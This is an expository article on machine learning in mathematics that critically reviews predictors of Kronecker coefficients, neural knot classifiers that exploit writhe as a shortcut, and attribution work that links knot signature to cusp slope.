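A partition can be drawn as rows of boxes, and flipping the drawing so that rows become columns gives its conjugate. The conjugate of (3) is (1,1,1). Conjugating a partition multiplies each of its traces by +1 or −1, depending only on σ. Conjugating two of the three partitions leaves the coefficient unchanged because the signs cancel, but conjugating only one can change it. For example, g((3), (3), (3)) is 1, while g((3), (3), (1,1,1)) is (1 − 3 + 2)/6 = 0.

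In 1938, Francis Murnaghan asked for a rule that would give the coefficients by counting objects, with no negative terms to cancel. *The Molecular Species Cα* (2026) still lists this problem as open. *On vanishing of Kronecker coefficients* (Ikenmeyer, Mulmuley and Walter, 2015) proved that deciding whether a coefficient is nonzero is NP-hard. *All Kronecker coefficients are reduced Kronecker coefficients* (Ikenmeyer and Panova, 2023) extended the result to the coefficients' limiting values as the first parts of the partitions grow. The extended result holds even when the partitions are written in unary, as tally marks, so the difficulty does not come from short notation for huge numbers.

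The theorem concerns what happens as n grows. The experiments use n up to 14, where a computer can work out every coefficient exactly.

### One number for each partition

The summary feature comes from Lee (2023), in *Data-scientific study of Kronecker coefficients*. Lee adapted principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which a set of data points varies most. The first step is to measure the distance between any two partitions of n, after padding both with zeros to length n:

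z(λ, μ) = |λ₁ − μ₁| + … + |λₙ − μₙ|.

These distances form a square table Z with one row and one column for each partition. Lee takes the leading eigenvector w of Z, which is the list of positive numbers satisfying

w(λ) = (1/κ) Σ z(λ, μ) w(μ),

where the sum runs over all partitions μ and κ is the largest eigenvalue. Lee then rescales w to run from 0 to 100 and calls the result the b-loading:

b(λ) = 100 · (w(λ) − w_min) / (w_max − w_min).

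(Ordinary principal component analysis would subtract averages first.) The equation for w gives a partition a high loading if it is far from the other partitions and a low loading if it is close to most of them. For n = 6, the partition (6) has loading 100, (5,1) has 37.25, (4,2) has 19.93 and (3,2,1), in the middle, has 0.

The loading of a triple is the sum b(λ) + b(μ) + b(ν), written b below. Triples with a low loading tend to have nonzero coefficients. Lee defines b* as the smallest loading among all triples whose coefficient is zero, so every triple with a loading below b* has a nonzero coefficient. For n = 20, b* is about 43.74, and 31.8 percent of the 246 million triples fall below it. But finding b* this way requires knowing which coefficients are zero. Lee computed b* up to n = 20 and, for six larger values of n, relied on a conjecture about which triples attain the minimum.

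Lee also observed that conjugate partitions have the same loading. This is because the distance z(λ, μ) is the number of boxes that lie in one drawing but not the other, and flipping both drawings doesn't change that number. Conjugating every partition therefore leaves Z unchanged, and since Z has only one leading eigenvector up to scale, w is unchanged too.

For n = 6, the triple (4,2), (4,2), (4,2) has coefficient 2. Replacing one (4,2) with its conjugate (2,2,1,1) gives a coefficient of 0, but the loadings add up to 59.78 in both cases. No formula in b can give the correct answer for both triples, and knowing the three loadings separately wouldn't help.

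### How good is 83 percent?

Butbaia, Lee and Ruehle (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients*, looked for explicit rules that separate zero from nonzero coefficients, working with one value of n at a time. With b as the only input, they found several. For n = 14, logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) gives

P(nonzero) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.0855b − 7.280)),

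which is above one half when b is less than 85.14. It is right about 84 percent of the time. They also fitted a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a type of network built from adjustable curves that a reader can plot. It suggested a cut-off at the average value of b, which is 72.07, and this gives 83 percent. A program that searches for algebraic expressions, applied to the outputs of a larger network, produced

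F(b) = [cos(√(cos(sin(log b²)²)) + cos(log b))]³,

with "nonzero" as the prediction when F(b) is at least ½. That also gives about 83 percent.

Although these formulas look different, they are nearly the same rule, which is to answer "nonzero" when b is below about 80. A direct search for the best cut-off also gives a value near 80, with an accuracy of about 85 percent. The cosines in the third formula seem to have no mathematical meaning. The formula wrongly predicts zero for b between 1 and 6, although at n = 14 every triple with b below 44.93 has a nonzero coefficient.

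At n = 14, 67 percent of the coefficients are nonzero, so a constant guess already scores 67 percent. A better baseline uses a theorem that mathematicians knew long before these experiments. Let d(λ) be n minus the largest part of λ. If g(λ, μ, ν) is nonzero, then

|d(λ) − d(μ)| ≤ d(ν) ≤ d(λ) + d(μ).

Lee (2023), in *Machine-Learning Kronecker Coefficients*, used these inequalities to filter the data for an earlier study. At n = 12, 280,009 of the 456,533 ordered triples have nonzero coefficients, and 49,614 violate the inequalities. By these counts, a rule that answers "zero" for the violations and "nonzero" for everything else is right 72.2 percent of the time.

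| Predictor | n = 12 | n = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "nonzero" | 61.3% | 67% |
| "Nonzero" unless the inequalities fail | 72.2% | about 75% |
| Cut-off on the b-loading | about 83% | 83–85% |
| Transformer | 99.42% | 99.06% |

The loading is therefore a useful feature, which halves the errors of a constant guess at n = 14. But a rule that is wrong on 15 percent of inputs does not solve the problem on average, however fast it is, and a constant guess is even faster. So Butbaia and colleagues' suggestion that the problem is not NP-hard on average does not follow from the polynomial running time of computing the loadings. The running time of Lee's method is also polynomial only in the number of partitions, which grows faster than any power of n. The same is true of the exact formula with traces. The loadings still have a practical advantage, because once they are tabulated, each new triple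 takes only two additions.

### Which entries matter to the small networks

Butbaia and colleagues also trained networks on the partitions themselves, written as 3n numbers. One network, with two hidden layers of 16 units, was about as accurate as the b-loading rule. They computed its saliency for n from 6 to 14 and found that it was high for the first and last few entries of each partition and low for the middle ones. They then trained a new classifier on only the first three and last three entries of each partition. It was almost as accurate as the original, which they took as confirmation that these entries are the most important.

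The retraining shows that these 18 numbers contain nearly all the information that such a network can exploit, but not that the first network relied on them. Butbaia and colleagues' own Kolmogorov–Arnold networks responded mainly to the first half of each partition. They explain that either set of entries largely determines the rest, because the parts decrease and add up to n. Both sets give accuracies in the mid-80s.

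Another reason to doubt the role of the last entries is that they are usually zero. At n = 12, a partition's last three entries are all zero unless it has at least ten parts, and only 4 of the 77 partitions do, so all nine of these inputs are zero in 85 percent of triples. High saliency there describes the network's response to a change that seldom occurs in the data. Retraining on the first three entries alone would be a simple control, but Butbaia and colleagues report no such test.

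One of their results suggests what the b-loading leaves out. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network with one hidden layer reached 83 percent at n = 12, and after pruning it used a single hidden unit. It applied a curve to each entry, added up the results and compared the total with a cut-off. The b-loading rule also adds up a score for each partition. An additive score can't represent the effect of conjugation, where conjugating one partition may change the answer and conjugating a second always restores it. Adding a second hidden layer, which allows the partitions to interact, raised accuracy to 89 percent. This is above the 85 percent ceiling for b, though whether conjugation accounts for the gain is unknown.

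### What the transformer adds

The transformer has 12 layers and receives each entry of the three partitions as a symbol, with a label for the partition it came from. Butbaia and colleagues trained it on about two thirds of the triples for a given n and tested it on the rest. It scored 99.42 percent at n = 12, 99.65 at n = 13 and 99.06 at n = 14. They compare these scores with the best result from Lee's earlier study, in which an ensemble of decision trees scored 98.45 percent at n = 14. But Lee had balanced the two classes and removed the triples that violate the inequalities, so the results may not be directly comparable.

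They did not compute saliency for the transformer, probe its layers or intervene on its activations. Their claims about which features matter concern only the smaller models. Butbaia, Lee and Ruehle (2026), the journal version of the paper, still lists interpreting the transformer as future work.

The scores alone are enough to rule out that the transformer relies only on b. At n = 14, the best cut-off on b is wrong for 15 percent of triples, and the transformer is wrong for 0.94 percent. Even if all the transformer's errors fell among the triples that the cut-off gets wrong, the transformer would still get about 94 percent of those triples right, assuming that both figures refer to the same mix of triples. It may compute something like b and correct it with other evidence, or it may use other evidence throughout.

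The transformer may also be recalling answers from its training data. The 456,533 triples at n = 12 include every ordering of the same three partitions, and only 79,079 are distinct if order is ignored. Butbaia and colleagues do not report keeping the orderings of a triple together when they divided the data. If a random third of the ordered triples went into the test set, 99.2 percent of the test triples would have a reordered copy in the training set, with the same answer. A program that stored the training answers, ignored order and guessed "nonzero" for the remaining triples would score about 99.7 percent, slightly more than the transformer.

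The transformer could use those copies only if it learned that order is irrelevant, and nobody has shown that it does. Similar triples can help even without exact copies. In Lee's earlier study, a method that takes its answer from the most similar training examples scored 92 to 94 percent on balanced data, where guessing scores 50 percent.

*PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, November 2026), a follow-up, describes a system in which a language model trains small predictors, interprets them and turns the findings into conjectures. For the Kronecker coefficients, the system avoided the problem of reordered copies by sorting each triple into a standard order. It trained on all 1,095 triples with n from 3 to 7 and tested on 6,984 triples with n = 8 or 9. An ensemble of decision trees was right 89.09 percent of the time, compared with 77.51 percent for logistic regression. The classes are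 close to balanced at these sizes, so always guessing the same class would score not far above 50 percent. Some of what a model can learn about these coefficients therefore carries over to larger n, where memorized answers don't help.

The trees relied most on the largest parts of the partitions, which led the system back to the inequalities above. But the trees also correctly identified 1,145 zeros that satisfy the inequalities, so they must have used something more. The system tried a version of the inequalities that subtracts the two largest parts from n instead of only the largest. This version fails for partitions of 3. For (1,1,1), (2,1) and (2,1), the differences are 1, 0 and 0. Since 1 is more than 0 + 0, the version predicts a zero, but the coefficient is 1.

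Zeng and colleagues also show how much easy cases can raise a score. On a separate task, predicting whether a coefficient is at most 2, the trees scored 72.22 percent at n = 10 and 11. The system then removed the triples for which known theorems bound the coefficient by 2 or 3 and trained again. Accuracy on the remaining triples was 59.72 percent, compared with 53.23 for a constant guess. Only 348 training triples were left, which may explain part of the drop.

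### Comparing triples with equal loadings

A direct test of how much the transformer depends on the b-loading would hold the loading fixed. One would group the test triples by their value of b, keep the groups that contain both zero and nonzero coefficients, and measure the transformer's accuracy within each. Any rule based only on b gives the same answer for every triple in a group, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5. Since one answer is far more common in many groups, one should measure accuracy separately for zero and nonzero coefficients and then average the two.

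Conjugating any selection of the three partitions in a triple gives a group of up to eight triples with the same b. Triples that differ by two conjugations have the same coefficient, so each group contains at most two values. A group is useful if exactly one of its two values is zero, as with (4,2), (4,2), (4,2) and (4,2), (4,2), (2,2,1,1). Groups of unrelated triples with nearly equal loadings would also be needed, because a network might have learned the effect of conjugation and little else.

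The split between training and test data has to change first. A triple can have up to 24 equivalent forms, from six orderings of its partitions and four ways of flipping none or two of them, and all these forms should go into the same set. Otherwise the transformer could get a test triple right by memorizing an equivalent one from the training data.

Given the overall scores, the transformer will probably do well within many groups on the existing split. If its accuracy falls to chance on the new split, its advantage over the cut-off came from equivalent triples in the training data. If its accuracy stays high, the transformer has learned something about the coefficients that b does not capture.

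High accuracy within groups would still leave open whether the transformer uses b. A first check is whether it fails more often on nonzero coefficients with b well above 80 and on zeros with b well below it, as it should if b is one piece of its evidence. Such a pattern could also come from another feature that varies with b, so the next step would be to train a linear probe to read b from a hidden layer, remove the direction that the probe uses, and see whether the answers change more than they do after removing a random direction of the same size. The conjugate pairs are also well suited to activation patching. The two inputs in a pair differ in one partition but have the same b, so if patching an activation from one run into the other changes the answer, a difference in b cannot be the cause.

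## Knots given as curves in space: writhe in place of topology

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space that doesn't touch itself. Two knots have the same type if bending and stretching can turn one into the other, without cutting the loop or passing it through itself. A loop that can become a plain circle this way is an unknot, however tangled it looks. The simplest loop that can't is the trefoil, made by tying an overhand knot in a string and joining the ends. Tables of knots label each type by the smallest number of crossings in any flat drawing of it, followed by a serial number. The unknot is 0₁, the trefoil is 3₁ and the figure-eight knot is 4₁. The two types with five crossings are 5₁ and 5₂.

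Wolfgang Haken found an algorithm that decides whether two knots are equivalent, but it takes exponential time. Vandans, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying knot types of polymer conformations by machine learning*, noted that nobody knew whether a polynomial-time method exists even for recognising the unknot. In practice, people compute invariants such as the Alexander polynomial, which takes only polynomial time but is the same for the unknot and infinitely many other knots.

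The networks in this section receive a knot as a curve, given as a list of points in space, rather than as a table of its known invariants. The curves nearly always come from a simulation of a long, flexible molecule, and how the simulation samples them matters a great deal.

### What writhe measures

Suppose we look at a curve from some direction and travel along it. Each crossing in this view counts as +1 or −1, depending on which way the lower strand passes under the upper one, and the sum is the writhe of that view. The writhe of the curve in space is the average over all viewing directions, which equals

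Wr = (1/4π) ∮∮ (dr₁ × dr₂) · (r₁ − r₂) / |r₁ − r₂|³,

where r₁ and r₂ each run once around the curve. If the curve consists of N straight segments, the integral splits into one contribution Ω[i][j] for each pair of segments. These contributions form an N × N table called the writhe matrix, and its entries add up to the total writhe.

Writhe is not a knot invariant, because twisting a small coil into a curve changes the writhe by up to about 1 without changing the knot type. Thompson, Maalouf and Klotz (2025), in *The space writhes and signatures of polymer knots*, draw one trefoil in three ways, with writhes of 6.7, 3.42 and 3.24. An unknot with enough coils can also have any of these writhes.

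Thompson and colleagues simulated all 249 knots with 3 to 10 crossings as jiggling chains of beads, and the average writhe of each type was almost equal to the writhe of its tightest known form. This is about 3.4 for the trefoil and zero for both the figure-eight and the unknot. They report the mathematician Yuanan Diao's explanation that every change that raises the writhe has an opposite that lowers it by the same amount, so the fluctuations cancel. If the fluctuations are also small, nearly every simulated trefoil has a higher writhe than nearly every simulated unknot, and a network can tell them apart by adding up the entries of the writhe matrix.

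### Networks that name the knot

Vandans and colleagues trained networks on chains of 100 beads, with two million examples of each of the five simplest knot types. A recurrent network, which processes the beads in order along the chain, classified the knots correctly 99.59 percent of the time.

The researchers worried that the network might be using something other than the knot type, such as the curve's size. As a control, they split two million trefoils at random into two groups, labelled the groups differently and trained the same kind of network to distinguish them. Its accuracy stayed at 50 percent, compared with more than 95 percent at separating unknots from trefoils. They concluded that the network learns no feature other than the knot type. But random labels are unrelated to every property of the curves, including size and writhe, so no shortcut could have helped in the control.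 The result makes memorization an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out the use of features that vary with the knot type.

Other results should have raised suspicion. In *Machine Learning Understands Knotted Polymers*, Braghetto, Kundu and Baiesi were surprised that coordinates gave the best accuracy of all the inputs they tried, because rotating a curve changes its coordinates but not its knot type. In *Geometric Learning of Knot Topology*, Sleiman, Conforto and colleagues (2023) replaced the coordinates with writhe. A simple network given the writhe matrix distinguished all 250 knots with up to 10 crossings with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 17 percent from coordinates. They suggested that the pattern of local writhe might be a unique signature of the knot type, but also found that accuracy fell significantly on curves generated by a different method.

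Two later networks scored as well or better. In *Recognizing and generating knotted molecular structures by machine learning*, Zhang, Zhu and Dai (2025) built a transformer that distinguished eight knot types with an average accuracy of 99.39 percent. It was about 4,500 times faster than a program that computes Alexander polynomials. Braghetto, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational autoencoders understand knot topology*, reached 99.8 percent on five types with a network that compresses each curve to 32 numbers before classifying it.

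Braghetto and colleagues wrote that their network "has grasped complex topological concepts", citing how it arranged the compressed curves. For example, torus knots, which can lie on the surface of a doughnut, formed a line from the simplest to the most complex. The network also separated the mirror images of two knots that were not in its training data, although the standard polynomial invariants are the same for each knot and its mirror image. Writhe could produce both effects. The first two torus knots, 3₁ and 5₁, have average writhes of about 3.4 and 6.3, so sorting by writhe also puts them in order. Reflection reverses the sign of the writhe, so a network that responds to writhe can separate mirror images of any knot type whose average writhe isn't zero.

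### Screening the data for shortcuts

*Shortcut learning in geometric knot classification* (Mihajlovic and Michieletto, 2026) tests whether such networks rely on geometry. Michieletto had also worked on the network of Sleiman and colleagues. The two researchers reduced the task to telling unknots from trefoils, arguing that any shortcut must already be present in the simplest case. They made three datasets with 1,000 curves of each type and 100 points per curve. Two came from the usual molecular simulation, one at the standard temperature and one at ten times that, where the chain moves more freely. For the third, they wrote a new sampler, GEOKNOT.

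GEOKNOT moves a curve on a cubic lattice. Some of its moves are small and can't change the knot type. Others swing a large piece of the curve around an axis, which explores shapes faster but can change the type. The program therefore checks the Alexander polynomial and two further invariants, and undoes the moves if the type has changed. It also favors shapes whose writhe and other measurements fall in rarely visited ranges. This spreads both knot types over a wide range of values, so that they overlap. Finally, the program shifts the points off the lattice by a small random displacement.

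They then screened each dataset by measuring how closely individual geometric features track the labels. The measure is mutual information. For a feature X and a label Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values, and it says how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. It is zero if the two are independent. With two equally common labels and natural logarithms, it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

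| Feature | Simulation, standard temperature | Simulation, high temperature | GEOKNOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total writhe | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Sum of distances between points | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Largest distance | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Total curvature | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

At the standard temperature, total writhe alone distinguishes unknots from trefoils almost perfectly. Total curvature is nearly useless for this. Every knotted curve has a total curvature above 4π, by the Fáry–Milnor theorem, but a long, jiggling unknot can easily have that much too.

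These scores describe the dataset, and Mihajlovic and Michieletto stress that a high score doesn't prove that a network uses the feature. For example, they moved every curve to a common centre and rescaled it before training, so overall size was of little use to the coordinate networks despite the high score for distances. They also warn that a low score doesn't rule out more complicated shortcuts.

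The scores can also be turned into limits on accuracy. By Fano's inequality, a score of 0.47 means that no rule based on total writhe alone can be right more than about 94 percent of the time on the high-temperature data. For GEOKNOT, a score of 0.03 gives a limit of about 62 percent. Small as it looks, 0.03 therefore leaves room for a rule that is noticeably better than guessing. (These limits are new calculations, and they inherit whatever error there is in the estimated scores.)

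### Networks with only the summary features

Next, Mihajlovic and Michieletto trained the same small feed-forward network on three kinds of input: coordinates, the writhe matrix, and the summary features flagged in the screening.

| Data | Coordinates | Writhe matrix | Summary features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, standard temperature | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Simulation, high temperature | 99.9% | 96.7% | 83.1% |
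| GEOKNOT | 49.9% | 67.2% | 62.3% |

On the standard data, networks given a few numbers that are not invariants do as well as networks given the full curve, so a score of 99.9 percent on that data is not evidence that a network has learned topology. At high temperature, networks given the summary features are much less accurate than those given the coordinates, and Mihajlovic and Michieletto accept that they can't completely explain the networks' accuracy. The 94 percent limit for total writhe alone supports this, because a coordinate network that is right 99.9 percent of the time must be using something else, although that could be another feature of the geometry.

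To summarise such comparisons they define a shortcut index,

τ = (accuracy with the summary features) / (accuracy with the original input).

A value near 1 is meant to indicate that the original network probably relies on the shortcut. The trouble with this ratio is that guessing already scores 50 percent. Summary features with no information at all would give an index of 0.5 against a perfect network, and an index of 1 against a network that also guesses. A better version counts only the accuracy above chance,

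τ′ = (accuracy with the summary features − 0.5) / (accuracy with the original input − 0.5).

For the coordinate network at high temperature, this is (0.831 − 0.5) / (0.999 − 0.5), or 0.66.

| Data and original input | τ as published | τ′, above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard temperature, either input | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| High temperature, coordinates | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| High temperature, writhe matrix | 0.86 | 0.71 |
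| GEOKNOT, writhe matrix | 0.93 | 0.72 |

The correction matters most for GEOKNOT. The published index of 0.93 suggests that the writhe-matrix network depends on shortcuts almost entirely, but the main reason it is so high is that both networks are close to guessing. Even 0.72 is a rough figure. The test sets contain only about 300 curves, so each of the two GEOKNOT accuracies has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, and the gap between them is less than 5 points. (For GEOKNOT coordinates the index makes no sense, as Mihajlovic and Michieletto recognise, because that network is no better than chance.)

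Both versions of the index rely on retraining, so they measure how much information the summary features contain, not what the original network uses. Mihajlovic and Michieletto claim more than this when they write that the networks are using these features and call the index a lower bound on how much more complex models rely on them.

Their saliency analysis has a similar gap. Total writhe had by far the highest saliency at the standard temperature, but they computed this for the network trained on the summary features. The ranking shows which of those features that network responds to most, and the coordinate network never received any of them. Total writhe and the sum of distances are also nearly duplicates at that temperature, so the ranking may partly reflect the network's starting weights.

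### Old networks on new curves

Mihajlovic and Michieletto obtained more direct evidence by testing their own networks and three published ones, with the original architectures and weights, on curves where the features no longer correlate with the knot type. Their own networks, trained on simulated curves and tested on GEOKNOT, scored about 50 percent with coordinates and about 70 percent with writhe matrices.

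| Published network | Possible answers | Simulation, standard temperature | Simulation, high temperature | GEOKNOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleiman and colleagues | 5 | 100.0% | 96.7% | 52.3% |
| Braghetto and colleagues | 5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 31.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | 97.7% | 97.2% | 14.4% |

The GEOKNOT test set contains only unknots and trefoils, in equal numbers, so a program that always answers "unknot" would score 50 percent, however many answers it could choose from. The first network barely beats this baseline, and the other two score far below it. Mihajlovic and Michieletto describe all three scores as slightly better than chance. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time with five possible answers and 12.5 percent with eight. To score as low as 14.4 percent, a network must either systematically confuse unknots with trefoils or assign most curves to knot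 types that aren't in the test set. The second seems more likely, since a heavily tangled unknot resembles a simulated knot with many crossings, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm it.

The falls show that the networks' rules don't carry over to these curves, but it is less clear which difference between the datasets is responsible. The GEOKNOT curves have a much wider range of writhe, but they also began on a cubic lattice, so their corners are probably sharper than any that a stiff simulated chain would form. A network could fail because of these corners even if it made no use of total writhe. Smoothing the corners while keeping the writhe roughly constant would help separate the two explanations.

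Good scores on kinds of simulation a network wasn't trained on are also weak evidence against the writhe explanation. The network of Braghetto and colleagues was trained on fully flexible chains squeezed into a sphere and scored 100 percent on the unconfined chains used here. But the average writhe of a knot type hardly depends on the kind of curve. Thompson and colleagues generated trefoils by joining random points on a sphere with straight sticks, and the average size of the writhe was 3.38, close to the value for simulated chains. A rule based on writhe could therefore still work on a different kind of simulation, as long as the writhe values don't spread too widely.

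### Deforming an unknot

A function that computes the knot type gives the same answer at every stage of a deformation. Mihajlovic and Michieletto tested whether networks trained on simulated data do the same, using GEOKNOT unknots that the networks had misclassified as trefoils. The program KnotPlot gradually relaxed each curve, removing unnecessary crossings until it was a simple loop, and they checked the Alexander polynomial at each step to confirm that the knot type hadn't changed. They also recorded the probability that the network assigned to "unknot" and plotted it against the curve's total writhe.

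In the two examples shown, one for a coordinate network and one for a writhe-matrix network, the network first classified the knot as a trefoil, then switched to "unknot" once the total writhe had fallen below 3. A rule based on writhe would have its cut-off in this region, between the simulated averages of 0 for unknots and 3.4 for trefoils.

The test's only new information is where the network's answer switched as the curve relaxed. The first wrong answer had already proved that the network's answer is not an invariant, because a network that calls one unknot an unknot and another a trefoil gives different answers for equivalent curves. The answer also had to switch at some point, since the relaxed curve ends up as the kind of unknot that these networks classify correctly. The location of the switch is weak evidence for writhe in particular, because relaxing the curve also removes crossings,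 opens the curve up and makes it look more like the training data. Any of these changes could be the cause, and two examples are too few to show that the switch usually happens near the same writhe.

A better-controlled deformation would change the writhe and little else. One could twist four small coils into a simulated unknot, all in the same direction, to raise its writhe to roughly the trefoil average. In a second copy, two coils would twist in one direction and two in the other, so that their contributions to the writhe cancel. Both curves would be unknots with the same number of coils and nearly the same length and curvature. If the network classified the first as a trefoil and the second as an unknot, total writhe would be the likely reason. Adding coils to trefoils to bring their writhe down to zero would test whether the effect is limited to unknots.

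### An invariant inside the writhe matrix

One might suspect that GEOKNOT is simply too hard, or that a writhe matrix doesn't contain enough information to identify the knot. Mihajlovic and Michieletto answered the second worry with a formula. The second Vassiliev invariant, v₂, is a whole number that mathematicians can compute from a knot, and it is 0 for the unknot and 1 for the trefoil. In its integral form it has two terms, and they approximated it using only products of entries in the writhe matrix:

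v₂ ≈ a constant × Σ Ω[i][k] Ω[j][l], summed over all i < j < k < l.

Total writhe adds up single entries. This sum instead uses pairs of entries, (i, k) and (j, l), whose segments come in the order i, j, k, l along the curve. The large entries that a small coil creates come from segments close together on the curve, which leaves little room for another pair of segments to interleave with them. So a coil can add nearly 1 to the total writhe but have little effect on this sum.

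On GEOKNOT, the approximation was −0.07 ± 0.21 for unknots and 0.72 ± 0.25 for trefoils, and it classified about 98.3 percent of the curves correctly. The writhe matrix therefore contains the information needed to separate these two types, even in data where total writhe is almost useless. Mihajlovic and Michieletto say this is not a general proof that writhe matrices determine Vassiliev invariants.

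The network given the same matrices reached only 67.2 percent. Mihajlovic and Michieletto take this to mean that their networks aren't powerful enough to learn the invariant, but a lack of data would explain it equally well. For 100 segments, the sum has about 3.9 million terms, and the network had about 1,600 training curves to learn it from. In earlier experiments by Vandans and colleagues, giving a feed-forward network ten times as many curves raised its accuracy on five knot types from 47.59 to 71.25 percent, and even the smaller dataset had 200,000 curves of each type. Mihajlovic and Michieletto also say that their work does not show that networks can't learn knot topology.

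### More than total writhe

Several results suggest that the networks use more of the geometry than total writhe. The simplest example is the figure-eight knot, whose average writhe is zero, like the unknot's. The published five-way classifiers still separate the two almost perfectly, so total writhe can't be enough. A study restricted to unknots and trefoils can't detect what else they use.

The networks trained on simulated writhe matrices scored about 70 percent on GEOKNOT. If the mutual information estimate of 0.03 is accurate, a rule based on total writhe could score at most about 62 percent there. In that case, the networks had learned something else from the simulated curves, and part of it also applied to GEOKNOT.

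In a follow-up, *Writhe-Based Polymer Link Classification Using Machine Learning*, the same group (Beda, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) looked for such extra information in links, which are sets of two or more closed loops. They simulated the six simplest two-loop links and trained a network on the links' writhe matrices. The network was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for a network given coordinates and about 17 percent for guessing. A link's writhe matrix has a block for each loop and one for the pair, whose entries add up to the linking number. This number is a true invariant that counts how often one loop winds around the other. The linking number and total writhe together are enough to separate all six links.

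Beda and colleagues then subtracted the average from every block, so that each one added up to zero, and trained again. This removed the linking number and all the total writhes, but accuracy only fell to about 94 percent. The pattern within the blocks is therefore nearly enough for the task by itself. Because the network was retrained, this doesn't show that the first network used the pattern. It also doesn't show whether the pattern reflects topology or some other regularity in the simulated curves. The same subtraction would be easy to try on the unknots and trefoils.

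They also tried to separate topology from geometry by adding random noise to the points. The noise reduced accuracy with writhe matrices to the level of guessing. Heating the simulation, which can't change the type of link, had little effect. They took this as a sign that the network's features are sensitive to topology. But noise strong enough to pass one strand through another also distorts the local geometry, so a network that relied on geometric patterns would fail too.

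Their data clearly showed biased sampling. A deformation can swap the two loops of the Whitehead link, so a thorough sample should give both loops the same distribution of writhe. The simulated distributions differed because the starting shape was not symmetric between the loops and the stiff chains rarely swapped places. Beda and colleagues expect that a real Whitehead link made of short, stiff DNA would have the same difficulty. The bias may not harm a network that only has to classify such molecules. Mihajlovic and Michieletto limit their own criticism in the same way. They accept that networks trained on simulated chains remain accurate for physical polymers that obey similar constraints, but they reject the inference from that accuracy that the networks have learned a topological invariant.

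## Knot signature and hyperbolic volume: from attribution scores to formulas

The networks in the previous section were trained to identify a knot's type from a curve. In the next two cases, a network predicts one of a knot's invariants from some of the others. Neither target is hard to compute. The signature takes only linear algebra, and standard software has computed the hyperbolic volumes of millions of knots. Davies and colleagues chose the signature partly because it is easy to calculate even for large knots. Their study set the pattern for using attribution in mathematics.

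### Signature and cusp shape

Every knot is the edge of some two-sided surface. The linking numbers between loops on this surface combine into a symmetric matrix. The signature σ is the number of positive eigenvalues of this matrix minus the number of negative ones. For one of the two mirror-image trefoils, the matrix has rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2) and eigenvalues −1 and −3, so σ = −2. For the figure-eight knot, it has rows (2, −1) and (−1, −2) and eigenvalues √5 and −√5, so σ = 0. The signature is always even, doesn't depend on the choice of surface, and changes sign when the knot is reflected.

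The network's inputs come from the geometry of the knot's complement, the region left when the knot is removed from space. Nearly all tabulated knots are hyperbolic, meaning that their complement has a geometry of constant negative curvature. Each hyperbolic knot has only one such geometry, so every length or volume in it is an invariant. Towards the missing knot, the complement narrows into an endless tube called the cusp. The boundary of the largest possible cusp is a flat torus, or equivalently a parallelogram with opposite sides glued together. One side, the longitudinal translation λ, corresponds to travelling once along the knot, and the other, the meridional translation μ, to travelling once around it. If the parallelogram lies in the complex plane with λ along the positive real axis, then μ is a complex number a + bi with b > 0.

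The natural slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λa / (a² + b²).

A path that leaves the meridian at a right angle eventually returns to it, having travelled one longitude minus some number of meridians, and that number is the slope. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The Signature and Cusp Geometry of Hyperbolic Knots*, give these values for two knots:

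| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁ | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −16 |

### From a dozen inputs to one

When Davies and colleagues began the project, nobody had defined the natural slope. They started with about a dozen geometric invariants of each knot. One dataset contained the roughly 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings, and another contained about a million random knots from diagrams with 80 crossings. Their network had three hidden layers of 300 units and one output class for each possible signature. It predicted the signature correctly for 78 percent of held-out random knots, compared with a baseline of 25 percent, and its errors were never larger than 2, the gap between neighbouring signatures.

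They then ranked the inputs by saliency. The top three were λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes their scores as far higher than the rest. The injectivity radius and the lengths of short closed paths, which both became important later, were among the next highest. A new network with only the top three inputs was as accurate as the first. This led the mathematicians to combine λ and μ into the slope, and a linear model using the slope alone also reached 78 percent accuracy.

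Davies and colleagues concluded that the slope captures all the information about the signature that the original network had extracted. But as with the parity rule for squarefree integers, equal accuracy doesn't show that two rules are the same. Two rules that are each right on 78 percent of knots can disagree on as many as 44 percent of them.

### A false conjecture and a theorem

The plots suggested that the slope is roughly 2σ. The first conjecture was that constants c₁ and c₂ exist such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

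|2σ − slope| < c₁ · volume + c₂.

Several large datasets from different distributions supported the conjecture, but it is false. The researchers found counterexamples by building about 36,000 knots from braids that repeat a pattern of tight twists.

Davies, Juhász and colleagues explain the failure by taking a suitable knot in which three strands run side by side in the same direction and giving the bundle q full twists. For large q, this changes the slope by about −9q but 2σ by only about −8q, so the gap between them grows by about q. The volume stays below a fixed limit however large q is, so no choice of constants can work. Random sampling rarely produces such knots, which is why a million random examples did not reveal the failure.

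Twisting also creates a very short closed path in the complement, and the injectivity radius detects this. Around each point outside the cusp there is a largest ball that doesn't run into itself, and the injectivity radius is the lower limit of these balls' radii. The theorem that replaced the conjecture says that, for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · volume / (injectivity radius)³.

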